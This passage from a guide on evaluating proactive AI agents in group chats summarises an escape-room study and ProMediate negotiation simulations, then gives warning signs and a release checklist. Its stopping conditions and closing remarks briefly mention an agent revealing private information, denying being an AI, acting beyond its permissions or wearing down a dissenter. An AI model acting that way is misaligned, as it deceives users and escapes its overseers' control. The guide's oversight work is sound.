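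A drop in people's own posts is hard to interpret, because members may be glad to have the agent do a chore or may feel there is no longer any point in sharing papers. Either way, the group may lose something, since PaperPing's users trusted their colleagues' recommendations more than the agent's. The agent also has less evidence to learn from. A team should count posts by people separately from posts by the agent, and ask those who have stopped posting why.

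#### Two agents in an escape room

Members' ratings can also be misleading. In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre et al. (2026) had six groups of four colleagues solve puzzles on two screens in the same room, with 20 minutes per puzzle. Each group worked once without an agent, once with a facilitator agent and once with a peer agent. The facilitator summarised the discussion and suggested how to divide the work. The peer offered an idea about the puzzle every three minutes and answered typed questions.

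Groups scored highest with the facilitator and lowest with the peer. Only the difference between the two agents was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that either was better or worse than no agent. But the peer significantly increased people's workload compared with both the facilitator and no agent.

Yet participants rated the peer higher than the facilitator for improving their coordination, and in interviews they never credited the facilitator for their better scores. They noticed the peer's suggestions because it said them aloud, while the facilitator's summaries mostly repeated what people had just said. If the researchers had relied on ratings alone, they might have recommended the wrong agent.

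The peer also divided some teams. People typed questions to it without telling the others, who then had to ask what it had said. Seven of the 24 participants said that using it made them less involved with their group.

Some effects lasted into later sessions. Groups that started with the facilitator often kept habits it had suggested, such as rotating between screens, after it was gone. One participant who had lost trust in the peer discouraged teammates from even looking at the facilitator. A team that withholds messages at random should expect similar carry-over between days.

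The study is small and can't settle whether peers are worse than facilitators in general. The researchers generated the peer's ideas in advance, and only about half of them connected the right parts of the puzzle. Both agents also spoke on a fixed schedule, whatever the group was doing. A peer with better ideas and timing might have done well.

#### Simulated negotiations

Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ProMediate*, measured an agent's effect on a group over time. They adapted six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School and had language models play the negotiators. A mediating agent could join in at any point. The researchers used five measures:

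- consensus change, the average agreement in the last ten turns minus that in the first ten
- topic efficiency, the gain in agreement on a topic divided by the number of turns that mention it
- response latency, the delay before the mediator speaks after agreement drops
- effectiveness, how much faster agreement rises in the five turns after the mediator speaks than in the five before
- mediator intelligence, an LLM judge's rating of how well a message addresses problems such as anger or misunderstanding

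The researchers compared conversations with no mediator, a plain mediator, and a mediator given instructions based on theories of mediation. The table shows the change in consensus in percentage points, with each figure averaged over 30 simulated conversations.

| Negotiators' style | No mediator | Plain mediator | Theory-based mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
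| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with no mediator, the theory-based mediator scored nearly four points higher among competing negotiators but more than four points lower among those who avoided difficult topics. Its average gain across the four styles was less than one point, which hides this difference. The researchers' blog post, *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, discusses the gain but not the loss.

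The theory-based mediator responded much faster than the plain one in every style, including the one where it lowered consensus, so speed was a poor guide to success. The paper defines latency in turns but reports it in seconds, which makes the exact figures hard to interpret.

The judge's ratings of individual messages were no better a guide. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a message's rating for intelligence and its effect on agreement. They suggest that good mediation can bring hidden disagreements into the open, so that agreement falls before it rises. That is plausible, but the ratings or the five-turn measure may also be unreliable. High message ratings are therefore not good evidence that the group is better off.

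All of these results come from simulated negotiators. GPT-4.1 wrote the mediator's messages in this comparison, and it also scored the agreement and rated the mediator, but human annotators agreed with its ranking of higher and lower consensus in 91 per cent of cases. More consensus is not always what a group needs, since an agent could raise it by wearing down the one person with a good objection.

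### Warning signs and a release checklist

People who dislike an agent often work around it instead of complaining, so the person who looks after it should watch for changes in how the group behaves.

| Warning sign | Another possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Members mute the channel or leave it | They have moved to other work | Ask them, or include the question in an anonymous poll |
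| Conversations move to private chats without the agent | The topic is sensitive | Ask what people avoid writing in front of the agent, without monitoring the chats |
| People post less than before | A project has ended | Compare with teams still waiting for the agent |
| Members answer the agent but not one another | The agent is raising more questions | Count replies between people separately |
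| Members stop correcting the agent | It has improved | Ask them to review a sample of recent messages |

Software may be unable to detect who has muted a channel, so a short monthly poll is worth running even when nothing seems wrong.

The following sequence would suit a small team. The thresholds are only starting points.

1. Agree on which kinds of message the agent may send, what makes each acceptable, and who can switch it off.
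2. Replay at least a month of history. Continue if the number of messages is one the team could tolerate and none reveals anything its readers should not see.
3. Run 20 pairs of cases with opposite norms. Continue if the agent gets both cases right in at least 15 pairs.
4. Show volunteers about 60 drafts. Continue if they accept 80 per cent on all four counts and no volunteer rejects more than half.
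5. Release one kind of message in one channel for three months, and withhold a fifth of the non-urgent messages at random.
6. Add other kinds of message or other channels one at a time. Repeat the replay and the paired cases whenever the model or its instructions change.

The team should also write down its stopping conditions before release, because people who have spent months on an agent will be tempted to explain away bad results:

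- Switch the agent off at once if it reveals private information, denies being an AI or acts beyond its permissions.
- Stop one kind of message if members reject five of the first ten. Stop sending it to a particular person as soon as that person asks.
- Pause and consult the team if two members mute the agent within a month, or if people's own posts fall by a third compared with the teams still waiting.
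- Pause if nobody has reviewed the agent's messages for two weeks, since none of the other conditions will work if nobody is checking.
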